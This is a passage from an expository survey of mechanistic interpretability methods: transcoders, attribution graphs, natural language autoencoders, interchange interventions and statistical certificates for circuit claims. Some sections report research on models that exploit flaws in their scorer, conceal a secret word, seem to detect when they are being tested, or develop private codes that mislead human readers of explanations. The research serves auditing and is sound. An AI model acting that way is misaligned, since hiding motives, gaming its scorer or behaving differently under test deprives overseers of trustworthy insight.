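To study a single prompt, they make the two models agree exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and copying the original's attention weights. They then draw an attribution graph, which connects the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection between two features is

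strength = activation of the first feature × weight from the first feature to the second

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential ones and group similar features by hand.

The exact agreement is automatic, as with the remainder in Steerling-8B, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. The replacement score is more informative. It measures the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's words through features rather than from the errors. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.617 over 100 prompts. It averaged 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations. Both scores measure how much the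 features account for in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that even a transcoder with no error uses the same mechanism as the original model.

### A transcoder that memorises an example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how the mechanisms can differ. The original network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each:

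output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either zero or random between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for the positive values of each number and one for the negative values.

Olah then made 5% of the training data the same list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer. A simple version of such a feature is

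memory feature = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which is 1 for the repeated list. If the transcoder adds this value to each of the first three outputs, it gets the right answer with one active feature, where the original method needs three. Memorising therefore lowers the sparsity penalty. The features that normally handled the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer responded to the repeated list.

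Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the original network recognises this list, but the original treats each number separately. The difference appears when one number changes slightly:

| First three inputs | Original network | Memory feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original's derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The full table of derivatives is called the Jacobian. For the first three numbers it has nine entries. In the original network, three are 1 and six are 0, since each output depends only on its own input. With the memory feature, all nine are 1. Olah adds a penalty to the training objective:

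penalty = sum of squared differences between the two networks' derivatives

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing every derivative would take too much computation in a large model, but comparing how the two networks respond to changes in random directions gives an estimate.

The penalty removed the memory feature in the toy model, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah mentions two difficulties with using it more widely. A transcoder can get around the penalty by adding features that are barely active but have large weights, which changes its derivatives while barely reducing sparsity. Language models also seem to spread each concept over units that help represent other concepts, which creates many small derivatives that may not be worth copying. Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. They show that a transcoder can memorise what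 the original computes, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Two steps that become one

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps, because its early features contribute directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues saw a mild case when they gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, and little is lost if the later layers only strengthen the same signal. But the researchers recognised that it could hide real interactions between layers.

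*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this with a hand-built network that needs two steps. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it must determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer computes

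answer = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1 and the answer is 1. If we change d to 1, e is still 1 but g isn't, so the answer is 0.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and produced the answer directly. Four others detected pairs that were equal. The resulting circuit is a lookup table that does not use e, f, g or h to compute the answer. Its replacement score would be 1, because it makes no errors.

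We can write a one-step calculation of this kind as

answer = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

This formula agrees with the original on all 16 inputs, but not on all others. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0. Comparing the derivatives of the final answers would not help much, because they are identical for every training input with an answer of 1. Olah's remedy would require comparing each layer separately, since the original's second layer responds to e and the shortcut's does not.

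The paper traces the problem to the training objective. A common sparsity penalty depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated into one. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4, or 2. If four features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes to later layers than when those layers have features of their own.

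The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a standard software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested that Gemma had just memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed two of these features in Gemma, it predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This is good evidence that Gemma uses something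 more general than a memorised licence. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that Gemma doesn't use.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, checked an attribution graph by intervening on the model it was supposed to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The graph contained both routes, one through "Texas" features and a more direct one.

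The researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude itself. The "Texas" features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. Next, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

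Intervening on the original model is a much better test than reconstruction error because the result could contradict the graph. If the "Texas" features had been a by-product with no effect on the rest of Claude, changing them would have left the answer as "Austin". An intervention also exposes the shortcut in the Boolean example. When the answer is 1 because e and g are both 1, forcing e to 0 in the original network changes the answer to 0, even though e plays no role in the one-step circuit.

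The swap does not show how much the original answer depended on Texas. Suppose the route through Texas added 3 to the score for "Austin" and the direct route added 2. A strong enough "California" signal could outweigh both, so getting "Sacramento" would not show how much each route had contributed. Lindsey and colleagues set suppressed features to negative values, which is a larger change than switching them off. Some other swaps needed a stronger signal, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

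Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard the Texas swap as the best available standard, but with a reservation, because the features still belong to the transcoder. Claude produced the answer, but the researchers chose what to change using the transcoder, which is a substitute for Claude. A group of features labelled "Texas" could represent something broader or narrower that has the same effect on this prompt.

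The graph also doesn't explain Claude's attention, because the researchers copied the attention weights from the original model. As a result, the graph can omit the main step in reaching an answer. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features on option B but could not show how Claude had identified B as correct.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the two models had changed in fairly similar ways, but they differed more in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successes they published are not typical.

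### Translating activations into English

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, another Anthropic paper, try to get a description in plain English instead. They adapt two copies of the language model:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
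2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

They train both copies to minimise the reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. They report the result as

variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

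An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor and penalises it for moving too far from its initial way of writing. The researchers acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

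The explanations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the claims made by the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were accurate 64% of the time about a passage's theme, 28% about people and other named things, and 24% about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several words rather than relying on single claims.

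### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. They imagine an explanation of an activation with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, we could delete the second claim, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse.

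The second part can affect the score if its wording helps the reconstructor. But it then gets credit for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him, but who may still be wrong about what the suspect did.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the text. Suppose the verbaliser writes "reward" whenever it should write "penalty" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before rebuilding the activation. The swap doesn't change the reconstruction score, but the text would mislead a reader. The proof shows that this is possible, but experiments have to show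 whether anything like it happens.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to testing this. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in the usual way, and began training another on deliberately false summaries. The second reached a variance explained of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong or implausible. Many of its explanations still quoted the text's last word correctly, which may have provided most of the information needed for the reconstruction. Another autoencoder, whose training began with only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, reached 0.67.

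The ordinary autoencoder was also inaccurate. Its share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their autoencoder. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also found that standard training added unsupported details, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do. A training signal based on the range of possible activations, rather than a single one, kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

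*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing them one at a time. In an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of the specific claims made a detectable difference. Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test misses some real effects.

Dingeto then generated stories and marketplace scenes from a template, so the correct description of each was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. For instance, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever a character is a merchant, if the reconstructor has learned to read "red" that way. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept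 their effect. This is strong evidence that the wording was a convention between the two networks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so their autoencoders probably did not rely much on exact wording. But a paraphrase of "the red mirror" still contains the false claim that the mirror is red, so this test could miss a code based on false facts.

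### Evidence that the translations are useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways rather than treating reconstruction as proof. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written the next one, the explanation mentioned a rabbit.

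The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then calculated

change = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

When researchers added a scaled version of this change to Claude's activation at the end of the first line, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The experiment shows that the edited words correspond to a direction in the activations that can affect a later rhyme. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned to write "rabbit", since adding a "mouse" signal might make "mouse" more likely even without a plan. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, though it did change Claude Haiku 3.5's at a different layer.

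A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Claude was told to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting change to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not insert an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment supports a causal link between the activation and the answer, but it can't distinguish between these two descriptions of the activation. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

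Other methods confirmed several findings without relying on edited explanations:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training examples that paired translated English questions with untranslated answers.
- A tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491. The explanations suggested that Claude had already calculated the answer, and an attribution graph supported this.
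- The researchers also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents that could use the autoencoder identified this hidden motive without access to the training data.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides another test with a known answer, using models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Translating the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version into text revealed the word for most of the models.

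These results are good evidence that the explanations can contain true and useful information that is missing from the model's own answers. That evidence comes from the planted secrets, training data and interventions, not from the reconstruction score, so it doesn't refute Šekrst and Geld. Šekrst and Geld accept that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings, but worry about cases where nobody can. For example, an auditor looking for a hidden goal in a commercial model has no planted answer to compare with the explanation.

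Their main example is whether Claude knows it is being tested. The explanations mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, even when Claude's own answers did not mention it. They also tended to mention it less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern. The evidence supports the claim that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

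Denamganaï tested whether explanations of a model's processing identify what caused its answer. He gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then ran the models again without it to determine whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, and automated readers of the explanations could recover little about its effect. These models are much smaller than Claude, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's autoencoders, but it does show that an explanation can leave out the cause of an answer even when the activation contains evidence of it.

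Dingeto's solution is to train the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, instead of changing the translation. On the synthetic scenes, new verbalisers then described those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalisers were correct only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also requires someone to choose the important facts in advance, but an auditor may not know what to look for.

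Šekrst and Geld would keep the autoencoders but test each claim about what a state does. If the claim is that a model is deciding to soften bad news, a researcher could edit it to say that the model is deciding to be blunt, rebuild the activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's own activation. If the model then delivered bad news more bluntly, the claim would have passed a test it could have failed. If the edit made no difference to the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score would not support the claim.

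## If changing the internals confirms an explanation, is the matter settled?

Swapping Texas for California was a good test because the result could have contradicted the attribution graph. Researchers who use a framework called causal abstraction go further and say that a network implements an algorithm if both respond in the same way to matching interventions. But one network can match several algorithms, and a small number of tests may not even establish that it matches one.

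### Copying activations from another input

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a donor, then copies some of the donor's activations into the base run and lets that run finish. If the copied activations carry the information that decides the answer, the network should give the donor's answer.

In a common test, a model has to name the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this naming task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads.

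| Run | Sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Donor | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |
| Base, with some heads' outputs copied from the donor | Same as the base | John, if those heads carry the answer |

The success rate of a set of heads is the share of sentence pairs in which the answer follows the donor.

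Wang and colleagues used related interventions to find a circuit of 26 heads. They describe its algorithm as finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. When they disabled the heads that normally copy the remaining name to the output, other heads copied it instead. A removal test would therefore understate the importance of the usual heads, as with Zhou and colleagues' two sufficient features. The circuit also failed the most demanding of Wang and colleagues' tests.

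To test a whole algorithm, a researcher works out what it would answer after each swap and checks whether the network gives the same answer. The network that detects the number 5 matches the algorithm "greater than 4, and not greater than 5", with unit A representing the first condition and unit B the second. If the base is 7 and we copy B from a run on 4, then A is 1 and B is 0, so the network outputs 1. The algorithm also outputs 1 when its first condition is true and its second is false. The two agree for every possible swap.

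### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one by itself. Eighty-five computed XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, they then looked for ways to label the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

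They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

An invented network with four units, P, Q, R and S, shows how two explanations can both seem right. It outputs 1 if P + Q + R − S is greater than 0.5.

| Inputs | P: only the first is 1 | Q: only the second is 1 | R: at least one is 1 | S: both are 1 | P + Q + R − S | Answer |
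|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair, P and Q or R and S, is enough to get every answer right without the other. One researcher might report that the network checks for "only the first or only the second", and another that it checks for "at least one but not both". Each would have a perfect circuit, but the network uses both methods together.

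An interchange intervention would reveal the omission here. If the inputs are 0 and 1 and we copy P and Q from a run on 0 and 0, R − S is still 1 and the answer doesn't change. But in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, many explanations passed even this stricter test.

Some of the 159 matches are compatible with each other. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different units as a different explanation, but a network may compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, in which case both locations are correct. However, two different algorithms matched perfectly, which is harder to dismiss.

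Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left fewer spare units, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

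These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They conclude that current tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, and that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation to accept, and they doubt that having one more unit is a good reason to reject an explanation.

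### When the mapping supplies the algorithm

In larger networks, a single unit rarely corresponds to one step of an algorithm. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a hidden state into a new list of numbers. They swap some of the new numbers between two runs and convert the result back into a hidden state. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's.

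An algorithm may match a network because of the map between them rather than because of the network itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof also relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps.

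If every input has its own hidden state, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs from their hidden states, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and return a hidden state that makes the network output that answer.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that training can find one. They took language models with random weights, which can't do the naming task, and tested an algorithm that determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, the models matched the algorithm in 100% of interchange interventions. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. These matches can't be evidence that the models use the algorithm.

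The theorem does not apply if the map must be linear, and with linear maps only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption. It reports that researchers had found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks but knew of no case in which a pretrained language model used a variable that it stored non-linearly.

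Even a linear map can find a mechanism that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added unit records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no connections to later layers, so it can't affect any answer. Suppose we test the false claim that the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women. The values in the table are invented, and a positive signal for grammatical number makes the model answer "are".

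| State | Gender unit | Number signal | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | is |
| Donor: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | is |
| Base with the donor's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | are |

In the map, the sum of the two activations is one variable. Replacing −4 with 2 adds 6 to the sum, and a rotation divides this equally between the two activations. The number signal rises from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are". The model never uses the gender unit and outputs "is" for both sentences without the swap, yet the swap appears to confirm that the woman's gender caused a plural verb. The output changed because the swap added half of the gender difference to the number signal.

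*Parasite Features* also reports false mechanisms of this kind in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

One useful check is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned. This check would rule out the lookup table but not necessarily the false gender mechanism, which depends on a working number signal.

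### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Swapping the outputs of whole attention heads requires no trained map, so it avoids the risk of a misleading one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these swaps to compare networks that perform the same task equally well.

Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence had contained an odd number of 1s. To test a set of units, they copied its activations from a donor sequence into a base sequence halfway through. Suppose the base starts with 100, the donor starts with 110, and both continue with 010. The base contains two 1s and the donor three, so a successful swap makes the network answer "odd" for the base.

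All 30 networks were 100% accurate. In ten networks, the smallest set of units with a success rate above 90% had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160M differed in a similar way. The runs used different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate on the naming task. Two models needed only one attention head to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads.

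A strict cut-off can exaggerate such differences. A model whose best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time counts as needing two heads, while an almost identical model at 89.9% counts as needing at least three. But the cut-off can't explain all of the differences, since the best single head succeeded 99.4% of the time in one run and only 23.6% in another.

The circuit can also change during training without much effect on accuracy. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from one to five. An explanation of an early version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later version that performs equally well.

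In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads were enough to pass on the answer at the last word, although Wang and colleagues' circuit had 26 heads. The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit that does the task while the other heads carry no information about the names. He and colleagues left the rest of the model working, so their result does not show that three heads are enough to work out the answer.

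### How many interventions does a claim need?

Nobody can test a language model on every possible sentence, so a success rate is an estimate from a sample. He and colleagues calculated how large the sample must be. They define a certificate as a rule for stopping an experiment and asserting a claim, with a probability of at most α of ever asserting it if it is false. For a true claim,

average number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D*

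where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the information distance from the network to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence an average intervention provides against that mechanism.

Suppose the claim is that a circuit succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest mechanism that would make it false has a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is p, then

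D* = p × log(p ÷ 0.9) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ 0.1)

If p is 0.95, each success is about 1.06 times as likely under the true rate as under 90% (0.95 ÷ 0.9), and each failure is half as likely. Because successes are much more common, the natural log of the evidence grows by an average of 0.0167 per intervention. With α = 0.05, the evidence has to favour the claim by 20 to 1. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so reaching that threshold takes about 3 ÷ 0.0167, or 180, interventions.

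| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90% makes the minimum amount of testing needed to certify the claim about four times as large. The certificates that He and colleagues designed came fairly close to this minimum. For the claims about Pythia-160M, they typically required 2.3 times as much testing.

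D* can also be zero because of what an experiment measures. He and colleagues describe a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that give identical outputs two steps after each input. Trials that only set the input and read that output cannot tell them apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit can, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, so looking inside a network can settle questions that measuring its accuracy cannot.

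Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and take the result at face value. He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time with 100 prompts. For example, a circuit that really succeeds 89.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of succeeding on at least 91 prompts out of 100. Even with 2,000 prompts, the method was wrong 16% of the time. The certificates contained no false claims of this kind in 3,600 attempts.

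The researchers then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the naming task, recalling countries' capitals, and multiple-choice questions. They searched for small sets of heads and estimated the success rates in a pilot study. Before starting the final test, they registered each claim and the resources they expected it to require. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the resources used were within the predicted range for 89% of them.

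The high share doesn't mean that most published claims about circuits are true. He and colleagues registered a claim only if its estimated success rate in the pilot was above the threshold, so they expected nearly all of these claims to hold. The result shows that researchers can certify such claims and predict the resources needed to do so.

In a model with 360 million parameters, it took 216 interventions to certify a set of three heads for the naming task but 14,093 to certify a set of five for the capitals task. In a later check, the first set succeeded 98.1% of the time and the second 90.7%.

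### What a certificate leaves open

Showing that three particular heads are enough is much easier than showing that no smaller set is enough, because the latter requires ruling out every single head and every pair. For recalling capitals in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, He and colleagues certified that three heads were enough with 100 interventions, but they needed 331,456 to rule out the pairs.

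In some cases, they could show that the smallest set was unique. In each of five models with the same design as GPT-2 small, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough for the naming task. This result is more encouraging than those from Méloux and colleagues' networks, but it establishes only which heads carry the answer, and the same heads could be part of several different algorithms.

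A certificate also doesn't show that the human label for a component is right. In the naming task, the base and donor sentences contain the same two names in the same order and differ only in which name is repeated. If copying some heads changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", those heads might carry the name "John" or the instruction "choose the second name". Both explanations predict the same result for every pair of sentences in the test.

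A different pair of sentences could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the base is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the donor is "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The donor's answer is "Tom", the first name in the sentence. Copying the heads from the donor into the base should make the model answer "Tom" if they carry a name, or "Mary" if they carry a position.

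Certificates apply only to the kinds of input the researchers tested. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that different wordings of the same task activated different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits fell into two groups that depended on the wording and had almost no overlap. People can word a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all. Training models with few connections did not clearly solve the problem.

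An average can also hide a complete failure on one wording. He and colleagues used 12 sentence templates for the naming task in GPT-2 small. If the templates were equally common, a set of heads could fail on every sentence from one template and still succeed on 91.7% of all sentences.

### Can several explanations be true?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect a network to have one true set of parts. A biologist can explain an animal's behaviour through its organs, its cells or its molecules, and none of these explanations makes the others false. The best choice depends on what the explanation is for. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, a three-step account of the naming task and an account in terms of 26 heads can both be true.

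In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network contains a single underlying explanation for researchers to find. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer, so giving the same outputs is not enough. But they accept that the most useful account of those steps depends on the reader's knowledge and goals. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

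The two views conflict less in practice than in theory, since both allow researchers to describe the same mechanism in more or less detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for harder cases, in which two explanations have the same goal and level of detail but describe different steps. They compare these explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, someone who only wants to predict or control the network has no reason to prefer one.

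Explanations that have passed the same tests so far may still imply different results on a test nobody has run. "The heads carry a name" and "the heads carry a position" can't both be right about Tom and Anna. Pluralism also can't justify the claim that gender determines the verb, because the model doesn't use the gender unit.
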